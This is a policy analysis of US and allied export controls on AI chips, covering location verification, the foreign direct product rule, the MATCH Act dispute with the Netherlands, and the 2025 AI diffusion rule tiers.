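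Other EU countries could undermine a Dutch condition too. Most listed goods move between member states without a licence, so a company could send accelerators to Germany and have its German branch apply to export them from there. German officials would have to require a licence, but they wouldn't have to make location verification a condition of it. A condition would work much better if all member states imposed it.

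#### Japan

Article 48 of Japan's act covers goods and Article 25 covers technology. Article 48 lets the government require a license to export any item whose export would "obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security", whether or not an international regime has listed it. Japan used this power in 2023 to control 23 types of chipmaking machine. In January 2025, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced plans to control 21 more items.

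CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary by different authors from the survey's, says that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can apply unilateral controls to items outside Wassenaar. This is legally wrong. Article 9 gives the Netherlands that power, and Article 48 gives it to Japan. Both governments used it in 2023, after a reported understanding with the United States. They announced their plans in March, and the controls took effect in July in Japan and September in the Netherlands.

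The commentary is more convincing about politics. It argues that both governments prefer to work through multilateral bodies, fear commercial losses and could not join a binding new regime without long legislative work. That may well be true of a treaty-like commitment to match American chip rules, but either government could still add an item to its own list. Governments' own claims about their legal limits also deserve some caution, because allied officials told CSIS that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine they had used existing powers for restrictions they previously thought would need new laws.

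#### South Korea

South Korea has the most restrictive law of the four. Article 19 of its Foreign Trade Act used to let the trade ministry list goods only "in accordance with international export control regimes". An August 2024 amendment added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". CSIS says this may allow controls agreed on by a smaller group of states. As of March 2025, South Korea had not used the amendment for advanced chip technology.

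The new wording still seems to require some kind of cooperation with other states, so South Korea probably could not list an item entirely on its own. An allied agreement on chip security might therefore supply the legal basis for a South Korean control. The Dutch and Japanese governments already have the power to impose such a control, so for them the agreement would be a political reason to use that power.

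South Korea already imposes security duties on chip companies through another law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. Firms that work with any of 76 listed technologies must secure their facilities and get approval before they export the technology. The law is meant to keep know-how in South Korea, not to track products abroad, so it would be a poor basis for location verification. But it shows that companies like Samsung and SK Hynix already work under detailed technical obligations.

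#### Taiwan

Taiwan's law matters most for accelerators, because the finished chips are exported from there. Taiwan does not belong to any of the four international groups, but it copies their lists into its own. It bases its main dual-use list on the EU's, so the new EU entry for AI chips could enter Taiwanese law too. Taiwan also keeps separate lists for Russia and Belarus, North Korea, and Iran, and restricts exports of 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China. The other three allies have no public China-specific controls of this kind.

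A Taiwanese licence condition could reach accelerators before distributors and resellers get involved, but enforcement is the weaker point. In October 2024, The Wire China reported that TSMC had been making chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them on to Huawei. Location verification on Nvidia's products would not have caught this, since the chips were not Nvidia's.

#### Conditions in the three Asian states

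The CSIS survey does not discuss licence conditions. The argument that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could require location verification rests on the general principle that a ministry that can refuse a licence can usually attach conditions to one it grants. This principle is a reasonable guide, but each country's statute could limit which conditions the ministry may attach.

Japan is probably the easiest case. Reuters reported in 2023 that its controls on chipmaking machines would not carry a presumption of denial, which leaves room for approvals with conditions, and the ministry already has an office that inspects exporters. A condition could achieve the most in Taiwan, but Taiwan would first have to make sure its control list covers accelerators. South Korea would have to list high-bandwidth memory, and because the memory has no location feature of its own, the condition would have to concern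 the customer's accelerators. That is harder to justify than a condition on the exporter's own goods.

### After the chip leaves

The largest gap in allied law appears after a chip is resold. CSIS found that none of the four allies has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. If the Malaysian company sells the accelerator on to China, American law still covers the chip. The Dutch government could punish the data centre for breaking its licence and refuse to approve further sales to the buyer, but it would have trouble acting against the buyer directly.

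In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms responded by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the controls. Accelerator production would be far harder to move than chemical production, but a trading company that buys and resells accelerators can relocate quite easily.

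The allies also have weaker tools against companies that fail a location check. The EU has no counterpart to the Entity List, so it has to use sanctions, which all member states must approve. South Korea's list follows United Nations sanctions, and Japan's concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Taiwan also keeps an entity list, but CSIS judges that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all have narrower powers over end users than the United States does.

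Someone would also have to investigate when a chip stopped responding. BIS had a budget of $222.4 million in fiscal 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export-control office the following year. CSIS considers even the American capacity inadequate. Allied licence conditions would therefore work better as a supplement to the American rule than as a replacement.

It is less clear whether the allies want such conditions. CSIS's chapters on the four record no proposal for location verification from any of their governments, but they came out in March 2025, two months before Huizenga introduced his bill, too early to cover any response to it. The EU entry of November 2025 defines AI chips only by their performance and does not call for any security feature.

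## Foreign direct product rules as pressure on allies

An American chip-security rule could reach accelerators from allied countries even if their governments never adopted one of their own. It would do so through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends US export controls to many goods made abroad. Since 2022 the United States has also used the FDPR as a bargaining tool, by exempting exports from countries that adopt similar controls. The MATCH Act, one of the bills on course to be added to this year's defence bill, would set a deadline for allies to adopt such controls. The Act covers chipmaking machines rather than security features inside chips, but it sets out in detail how the United States could make allies match an American control. Congress could write a similar law for location verification.

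### How US law reaches a foreign product

BIS has written several versions of the FDPR for different goods and buyers. Each version has two tests:

- Production: did the maker use certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology?
- Destination: is the product going to a certain country, company or use?

US law covers the product only if the answer to both questions is yes. The product doesn't need to contain an American part or ever enter the United States.

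The de minimis rule depends on what is inside the product instead:

US share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the foreign product

Controlled content means parts, software or technology that would need a US licence to go to the same destination as the finished product. For most destinations, including China, US law covers a foreign-made product if controlled content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and BIS has set it at zero for some sensitive goods.

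Suppose ASML sells a lithography machine to a Chinese chip factory for $60 million, and the machine includes $9 million of controlled American parts. The US share is 15 percent, which is below the ordinary de minimis threshold, so US export controls would not ordinarily apply to the sale. In October 2023, BIS cut the threshold to zero for certain ASML machines going to advanced chip factories in China, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring the sale of such a machine under US controls.

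BIS added an exception to the zero threshold for machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government listed the two ASML models concerned, and ASML began applying for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government cited its own security, but the American rule had also given it a reason to act, since listing the machines let it make the licensing decisions again.

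The FDPR could cover the same machine regardless of its share of American parts. ASML relies heavily on European technology, but its machines contain many chips, and nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment. Under the version BIS issued for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, one such chip inside a machine meets the production test, and a sale to China meets the destination test. ASML's machines stay outside this version only because BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands.

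Suppose a company in Seoul designs an accelerator with Synopsys software, and Samsung makes it in South Korea on machines from Applied Materials. If the accelerator sells for $10,000 and contains $500 of controlled American parts, the US share is only 5 percent. But the software and the machines both satisfy the production test, so a sale to China needs an American licence if the accelerator is fast enough to be on the control list. A sale to a Dutch company would not need a licence under the October 2023 version of the rule.

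That limit matters for location verification because chips must have the feature before anyone diverts them, even if they first go to a trusted country. To require pings from South Korean accelerators in Dutch data centres, BIS would need a much wider destination test, probably one covering the whole world.

### From Huawei to memory chips

The FDPR dates from 1959 but attracted little attention until BIS used it against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC went on making Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because their American content was below the de minimis threshold for US export controls. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too.

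TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020. The United States needed neither a Taiwanese law nor Taiwan's consent. The foreign direct product rule worked because TSMC could not run its factories without American machines and had American customers to lose. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, kept supplying Huawei and in 2023 agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for doing so. BIS would find it harder to punish a foreign company with no American suppliers or customers, but few large chip companies fit that description.

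In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules for exports to Russia and Belarus. It exempted about thirty countries that were adopting similar controls, including Japan and all the EU states. South Korea was not exempted at first, but BIS added it to the list in early March, after its government announced further controls. This is the best example of an exemption changing an ally's policy quickly. It was an easy case, since South Korea already opposed the invasion and its exports to Russia were small compared with its chip trade with China.

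The version for advanced computing followed in October 2022. Like the Huawei version, it did not exempt allies, but it identified products by their technical performance and applied to any buyer in China. An accelerator from TSMC therefore needed an American licence to be shipped to China, whatever Taiwanese law required. In October 2023, BIS extended the rule to more destinations and to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

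On December 2, 2024, BIS issued rules for chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The equipment rules covered foreign machines going to China and a wider range of goods going to named Chinese chip factories. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. The Dutch and Japanese governments had controlled similar machines since 2023, so the exemption left their companies under national licences. Some of the other exempt countries make almost no chipmaking equipment, and their general record of cooperation on export controls seems to have mattered more than any specific chip rule.

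BIS did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. South Korean toolmakers therefore came under American jurisdiction, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors did not. South Korea had a new power to join export controls agreed outside the multilateral groups, but had not yet used it for advanced chip technology. The lack of an exemption gave the South Korean government a reason to adopt its own controls. BIS may have intended this, or it may simply have judged that South Korea had no equivalent controls to recognize.

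South Korea had no exemption either when BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the items covered by the advanced-computing FDPR, so Samsung and SK Hynix needed American licences to sell it to China. The United States thus controls both finished accelerators and a South Korean component inside them without an equivalent South Korean rule.

### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 2, 2026. Huizenga, who sponsors the Chip Security Act, co-sponsored it. The original text gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. Later that month, Baumgartner offered a revised text in committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which gives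 allies 240 days with an extension of up to 60.

The bill would ask allies to require licences, with a presumption of denial, for "key chokepoint" equipment going anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This is equipment that none of these countries makes in large volume at a comparable standard. Allies would also have to presume denial for a much wider range of items going to advanced chip factories in those countries, and require a licence for anyone who services such items there.

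Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from most of these restrictions. The exemption matters to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and need foreign machines to keep those factories modern.

The April text sets out the following procedure:

1. As soon as the bill becomes law, the head of BIS and the Secretary of State begin talks with every allied country that makes the listed equipment. Because the list can include components such as lasers and optics, Germany would probably count.
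2. Within 90 days, they identify the equipment and the factories that need controls.
3. Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the talks, including any further incentives that allies need.
4. Within 240 days, they either certify that all these allies have adopted controls with "the same practical effect" or name the countries that have not. Commerce can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies are taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
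5. Commerce must then apply American controls to exports from the named countries.
6. If a named country aligns later, the agencies may remove the controls. If it weakens its rules after that, they must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that it has done so.

Even if an ally complied, the United States would not have to remove its controls, so the ally would have no guarantee of regaining its authority. If the United States did remove them, it would have to reimpose them once the ally's controls no longer had the same effect. American officials alone would make that judgment. They could also look beyond the text of the ally's law, because weaker "licensing administration policies or practices" would be grounds for reimposing American controls. For example, the United States could do so if the Dutch government copied the American rule but approved many more sales.

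To apply its own controls, the United States would need jurisdiction over the foreign machines. The bill covers foreign goods made with American technology and goods with any amount of controlled American content. It also covers goods containing chips "presumptively" designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. That probably includes almost every modern chipmaking machine. Commerce could also act indirectly by restricting how foreign toolmakers use essential parts that already fall under US law.

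Baumgartner's later version, offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill, makes some concessions to diplomacy. The agencies would have to consult allies when deciding which machines and factories to control, and they could report to Congress in confidence. Confidential reports might help a government that was willing to align but did not want to draw China's attention to it. The deadline, the consequences of missing it and the requirement to reimpose controls are the same as in the April version.

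### An agreement with a fallback

Under the MATCH Act, an ally would choose between adopting the control itself and having the United States apply it. ASML would lose roughly the same sales either way. If the Dutch government adopted the control, its own officials would refuse the licences and Dutch courts would hear any appeal; otherwise, Washington would make those decisions. This is a very clear case of coercive harmonization, because refusing would reduce the Dutch government's say in how the control worked without preventing it.

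Allies could still influence the result by arguing about the list, suggesting different rules with the same effect or asking for incentives. But they would be negotiating under a deadline set by American law, which BIS could not suspend indefinitely to get a better agreement. The April text also forbids extensions that would harm American companies' technology leadership over allied rivals. American toolmakers would benefit from equal restrictions, so allies have some reason to suspect a commercial motive as well as a security one.

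The 150-day deadline would be hard to meet even for a willing government. In 2023, the Netherlands took about six months to apply controls after announcing them, and Japan took about four. A 240-day deadline would be easier to meet, but a government would still have little time to negotiate before it had to start writing rules. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027 and the 240 days in late August.

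Neither the MATCH Act nor the Chip Security Act sets a deadline for allies to adopt location verification. The Chip Security Act's waiver clause only steers Commerce towards using its existing jurisdiction over foreign accelerators. A MATCH-style law for chips could give the other four states 240 days to adopt a location verification requirement with the same practical effect as the American rule.

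The Dutch government might propose surprise inspections instead of pings, and American officials would decide whether that was good enough. If South Korea adopted no rule, BIS would require a security mechanism in accelerators exported from South Korea if they met the production test. BIS could lift the requirement once South Korea passed a matching rule, but would have to restore it if South Korean officials later ignored chips that stopped responding.

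Judging whether two rules had the same effect would be harder for accelerators than for lithography machines. ASML sells a few hundred machines a year, each too large to move unnoticed, so the result of a ban on selling them to China is fairly clear. A location rule covers far more chips, and its effect depends on what happens after a failed check. American officials would want to know how many chips had stopped responding, how quickly allied officials had investigated and what they had found. An ally might have to share sensitive data about its companies' data centres to prove that its rule worked.

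The threat would also put more pressure on some countries than others. Taiwan exports most of the accelerators, but Nvidia's designs already fall under American law, so the United States could require the feature without a threat. South Korea and Japan would have more to lose if their own companies sold accelerators abroad. The Netherlands exports few accelerators, so threatening to regulate them would put little pressure on its government. The United States would have to threaten something the Netherlands valued more, such as ASML's sales, and that would be a much larger dispute than one about chip security.

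### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government objected much more loudly in November 2026, as the vote on the defence bill approached. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the government cited both sovereignty and economic risk to ASML.

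On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He said ASML could end up unable to do any business in China. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress as European concern about the bill grew (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

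By December 7 Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said, adding that his country could not accept the law coming into effect (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains. It joined partly in the hope of convincing Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary, but this did not stop the bill.

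Sjoerdsma's warning about ASML's business in China probably overstates the April text, which would still let ASML supply existing factories there owned by non-Chinese companies. But the likely cost to ASML is large. The company has told investors to expect about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Faisal. Darroch reports that the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected sales of less advanced machines to China to dry up. The two percentages refer to revenue in different years, but the bank apparently does not expect ASML to lose everything it now earns in China.

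Sjoerdsma objects that another country's legislature would set Dutch policy. This sovereignty objection would remain even if the bill cost ASML nothing. The Dutch government agreed in both 2023 and 2024 to restrict machines that the United States wanted restricted, so it does not object to every shared control. It might accept location verification in a negotiated agreement but reject the same rule if it came with a deadline and an American fallback. The United States met similar resistance in 1982, when it tried to apply its controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

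Japan and South Korea have different interests in the bill. Faisal names Tokyo Electron and ASML as companies whose sales and servicing the bill would restrict, so Japan faces much the same choice as the Netherlands. South Korea has fewer major toolmakers to protect. Its chip companies have more at stake in their Chinese factories, which the April text largely spares, and they might gain if Chinese memory makers could not buy foreign machines. But if American officials counted South Korea as an allied supplier, it would have to use its narrow legal powers to match the controls.

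### The case for a deadline

Supporters say the existing approach has left gaps that China is using. The original bill made this claim in a non-binding statement of Congress's views, and conservative groups, including the think tank American Compass, made the same argument in an August 2026 letter to House leaders. The letter called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they need, according to Semafor. By then the United States had spent more than three years seeking equipment controls from the Netherlands and Japan, and the rules still did not match.

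Since October 2022, for example, American staff have needed permission to service equipment at advanced Chinese chip factories, but the rule does not bind Dutch or Japanese engineers in the same way. Machines already in China stay useful for longer if someone can repair them, so controls on new sales are only partly effective. American toolmakers also lose business to foreign competitors while China keeps its access. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it supports a deadline only if further negotiation would probably fail. The September 2024 listing of ASML's machines suggests that smaller, more specific pressure can work.

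Supporters could answer that the listing came about ten months after the American rule took effect, and that China could buy machines in the meantime. The bill's drafters clearly worried about stockpiling, since they would require Commerce to explain how it was preventing it before giving allies more time. A slow negotiation on chip security would probably do less damage than a slow one on lithography, because country-level location checks need no new hardware, so companies could add them to some chips that have already gone abroad.

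### The final negotiations

In August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and the two other chip measures in the Senate's defence package. Support in Congress grew in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

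After Tim Scott gave his approval on December 3, the main remaining uncertainty was the terms. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align, as in the original bill, instead of the 240 in the House's later texts. Negotiators may have returned to the shorter deadline, or his report may reflect the earlier version. He also writes that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so, though Darroch still describes a ban.

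That weekend Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, said several senators' export-control measures were "baked into" the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). As of December 7, the MATCH Act was not yet law. Congress was due to vote later in the month, before the new Democratic majorities take over in January. If the vote slipped, the new majorities might not help the Dutch government much, since Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, supports all three measures.

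## Does US dominance in chip design make allied rules unnecessary?

The United States could try to do without allied rules by regulating the companies that design the chips. The case for this runs as follows:

1. American companies design nearly all the advanced accelerators sold outside China.
2. US law binds those companies, and it still applies when someone abroad resells their chips.
3. A security feature that the designer builds into a chip works wherever the chip goes.
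4. Matching rules in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would therefore add little.

The argument that US dominance makes allied rules unnecessary is stronger for a security feature than for a sales ban. A ban fails if buyers can turn to another country's suppliers. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans", according to CSIS. But an Nvidia chip in Rotterdam can answer pings whether or not Dutch law requires it. Nvidia would also have a reason to put the same firmware in every chip, since maintaining two versions costs more. BIS could also try to cover foreign rivals with the foreign direct product rule.

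### Who designs the accelerators

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. All three companies are American, as is AMD, another large seller. The largest foreign designer is Huawei. Epoch AI (2026) counts all Huawei accelerators as Chinese-owned because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad.

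By these figures, the American share outside China is close to 100 percent, partly because of which companies Epoch AI counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers four American designers and Huawei, which together supply "the large majority" of computing power, and Epoch AI has since added China's Cambricon. A small South Korean or European company would not be counted.

Nvidia's share is falling, at least by number of chips. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that Nvidia will ship 35 percent of these chips in 2027, and the report's growth rates imply about 49 percent in 2026. Most of this shift is from one American company to another, because the main gainer is Google, whose share rises from about 22 percent to 31 percent. The shift still makes an American rule somewhat harder to carry out, since Google's chips would also need a working location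 check.

Chinese companies are the only foreign designers known to ship accelerators in large numbers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia this year. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's output will have roughly 25 times the computing power of Huawei's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Google's chip supplier shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei's output for the whole year would come to about 750,000 H100-equivalents if all its chips were as fast as the Ascend 950.

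The table also includes the four smaller Chinese designers, using market shares from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Their unit figures are calculated from those shares and a market of about 2 million chips.

| Designer | Country | Chips shipped (approx.) | Period and market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 6 million | 2026, worldwide | Somala and Bye |
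| Google | United States | 800,000 | Third quarter of 2026, worldwide | You |
| Huawei | China | 1.5 million | 2026, worldwide | Somala and Bye |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | China | 140,000 | First half of 2026, China | TechNode |
| Cambricon | China | 100,000 | First half of 2026, China | TechNode |
| Kunlunxin | China | 80,000 | First half of 2026, China | TechNode |
| Hygon | China | 60,000 | First half of 2026, China | TechNode |

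Among the allies, South Korea probably has the most serious challengers. Rebellions designs accelerators that Samsung manufactures, while FuriosaAI uses TSMC's factories and memory from SK Hynix. Both design firms concentrate on inference, which means running trained models. In Japan, Preferred Networks designs a line of accelerators called MN-Core, and SoftBank owns the British designer Graphcore. Europe has Axelera in the Netherlands, whose chips mostly go into cameras and other equipment outside data centres, and VSORA in France, which designs for data centres. Public shipment figures for these companies are scarce, and their combined market share is probably tiny.

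### What US officials can do abroad

BIS can do a great deal on its own. It can refuse Nvidia a licence, demand its sales records, fine it, and put a foreign buyer on the Entity List. It can also question American companies about the chips they own. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Many of those chips stay in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for everywhere else.

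US officials cannot search a building in another country, seize the chips inside or force a witness to talk unless the host government agrees. International law lets a state make rules about some conduct abroad but not enforce them on foreign territory without permission, a distinction the Permanent Court of International Justice drew in the *Lotus* case in 1927. BIS posts a small number of officers abroad to visit buyers, but they too depend on the host's cooperation.

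Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government blocks an inspection for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. This gives a company that wants more chips next year a strong reason to let inspectors in, but a shell company that has already sold its chips has much less to lose.

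Nvidia could also write a right of inspection into its sales contracts. A private auditor who enters with the buyer's permission is not exercising the powers of the US government, so the host government would usually not have to consent. This is probably the best way to extend an American rule without foreign help. But the auditor cannot enter if the buyer refuses, and the contract does not bind someone who acquires the chips two resales later.

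Prosecutors face similar limits. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, for example, so an American indictment of a smuggling suspect there would achieve little unless Taiwanese authorities chose to act.

### When a chip stops answering

A feature designed in California will work in Malaysia as long as the chip has power, a network connection and intact software. CSET's researchers recommend that an independent company certified by BIS run the landmark servers. The company could rent space for them in ordinary data centres abroad. None of this requires a Malaysian or Dutch law, although a hostile government could order its network operators to block messages between the chips and the servers.

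Foreign cooperation becomes important once a chip goes silent, because somebody eventually has to inspect the racks in person. Suppose a country has 50,000 accelerators, and faults and maintenance silence 2 percent of them, or 1,000 chips, in a given month. If a smuggler removes four racks of 72 chips each that month, or 288 in all, the landmark servers will report 1,288 silent chips, more than three-quarters of which were not smuggled. Repeated checks would clear many of these, because a repaired chip starts to answer again, but the smuggler can gain several weeks by blaming a network fault.

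Some data centres have no outside connection, usually for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out that on-site audits could cover them, in which case the mechanism would rely on physical access from the beginning.

The United States would need fewer foreign inspectors if chips shut themselves down after missing several pings. The Act does not call for such a kill switch. It would be more intrusive than pings, and allied governments would probably object to it far more, so the United States might lose foreign goodwill by requiring it.

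The need for inspectors is still a weak argument for matching rules in the four allied states. Many of the inspections would have to happen in countries where chips change hands, such as Malaysia and Singapore. The United States would need an agreement with Malaysia to inspect a warehouse there, and a Japanese location rule would not provide that access. Taiwan is a partial exception, because its customs officers can open a shipment of accelerators before it leaves the island.

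### Would buyers switch to other chips?

If only American chips had to answer pings, some foreign customers might buy non-American ones. A market can shift quickly. In China, Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent in a year, to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode.

But the Chinese figures are weak evidence of how a company in Jakarta would react to an hourly message from a landmark server, because Chinese buyers were not choosing between tracked and untracked chips. Governments on both sides were discouraging the purchase. According to TechNode, US export restrictions limited Nvidia's supplies. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

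That company would have few attractive alternatives. A Huawei chip would give it a fraction of the speed, and Huawei has plenty of customers at home. Buying from Google or AMD would not help, because the Act would cover their chips too. The company could rent accelerators in the United States, where the Act would apparently not require the feature, but then Indonesian data centres would lose the business and Nvidia would still make its sale.

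The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would win customers because BIS could safely approve more sales. Without the checks, it says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. This is plausible for Malaysia and Singapore, where exporters now need a licence, so buyers may be comparing a chip with location checks to a long wait or a refusal. It is less convincing for the Netherlands and Japan, where buyers have had easier access and would mostly notice the new burden. The argument also depends on BIS relaxing its controls in return, which the bill does not require. The group's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips a year is badly out of date, since Huawei shipped nearly three times as many in China in six months.

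No country has yet tried a mandate like this, so there is no direct evidence of how buyers would respond. American companies would probably lose few sales over a light software check in the next few years. The customers most likely to leave are governments buying for military or intelligence use, because they have the most to hide and may accept a slower chip to avoid a foreign signal.

### Allied control over other designs

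Allied states could regulate their chip factories if foreign designers did start to win customers by leaving the feature out. TSMC also makes chips for AMD, Broadcom and the large cloud companies, according to IBTimes Australia, so Taiwan could require the feature in every accelerator made in a Taiwanese factory, whoever designed it. That would cover FuriosaAI's chips but miss those that Samsung makes for Rebellions, so South Korea would have to act as well. South Korea could also bar its companies from supplying memory for accelerators without the feature.

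The Netherlands has a more powerful tool, but it is harder to use. It could allow ASML to sell lithography machines only to factories that accept the condition, but halting sales to Samsung over a piece of firmware would be so disproportionate that nobody would believe the threat.

The Chip Security Act does not require companies that only fabricate chips to fit them with security mechanisms, so Taiwan could not simply copy the American text and would have to write a duty for TSMC. TSMC could check that a finished chip contains a security module and signs a test message, but not that its owner keeps the software intact two years later. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, is a partial precedent. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, so factories already have to look closely at what their customers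 design.

These tools would do little about Huawei. The Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators without EUV machines, which ASML cannot sell to China. The allies could attach conditions to the older equipment they still sell there, but Beijing would be very unlikely to let a foreign server track chips in Chinese data centres. Allied factories therefore give much more control over designers in friendly countries than over America's main rival.

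### How much market share would matter

For now, the United States can build location checks into nearly every accelerator sold outside China, run them, and cut off suspicious buyers without any new allied law. It needs other governments to inspect chips that don't respond to the checks, seize diverted ones, and arrest smugglers. They can do this without adopting a location rule of their own.

A loss of market share could change this, depending on who gains it. If a Malaysian data centre buys Huawei chips, Nvidia loses a sale and Huawei earns money to improve its next design, but China gains no computing power from having its own chips in Malaysia. If the data centre instead buys fast South Korean accelerators that lack the feature, a smuggler can take them to China and no landmark server will detect the move. When the aim is to stop diversion, sales by allied designers are therefore a better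 warning sign than sales by Huawei.

Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia will make roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, if most of its chips are about as fast as the B300. By a rough calculation, allied designers would have to sell untracked chips with about a third of that computing power to match the smuggled total if smugglers diverted one chip in ten, or about 3 percent if smugglers got all of them.

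No allied designer appears to be close to that level. South Korea is the country to watch because it has promising designers as well as its own factories and memory production. Its government might find a security rule easier to accept now, before those designers have large export sales to protect.

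## Allied country tiers in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three groups and let companies earn better access to AI chips by protecting their data centres. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule still gives some idea of how allies might respond if the United States offered them easier access in return for location checks.

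### The three groups

| Group (or "tier") | Members | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | No licence and no limit, for companies with headquarters in the group |
| Middle | About 150 countries, including Poland, Singapore and Israel | A licence for large orders, and a cap for each country |
| Bottom | Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

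The list in BIS's *Part 740* included ten EU members: the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight partners were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All four allied chip-producing states were therefore in the highest tier open to foreign countries, but 17 of the EU's 27 members were not.

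Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million in total processing performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 of them:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

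Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the federal code's text of the exemption, a buyer had to be located in a top-tier country, and its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in one. A Polish company therefore could not avoid the cap by building in Rotterdam and then moving the chips to Poland.

### Trusted operators

The rule also offered two kinds of authorization to individual companies. A company from the top group could seek universal status, which let it build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each. National status was open to companies from anywhere except the bottom group, and covered up to 320,000 chips over two years. Chips bought under either status did not count towards a country's cap.

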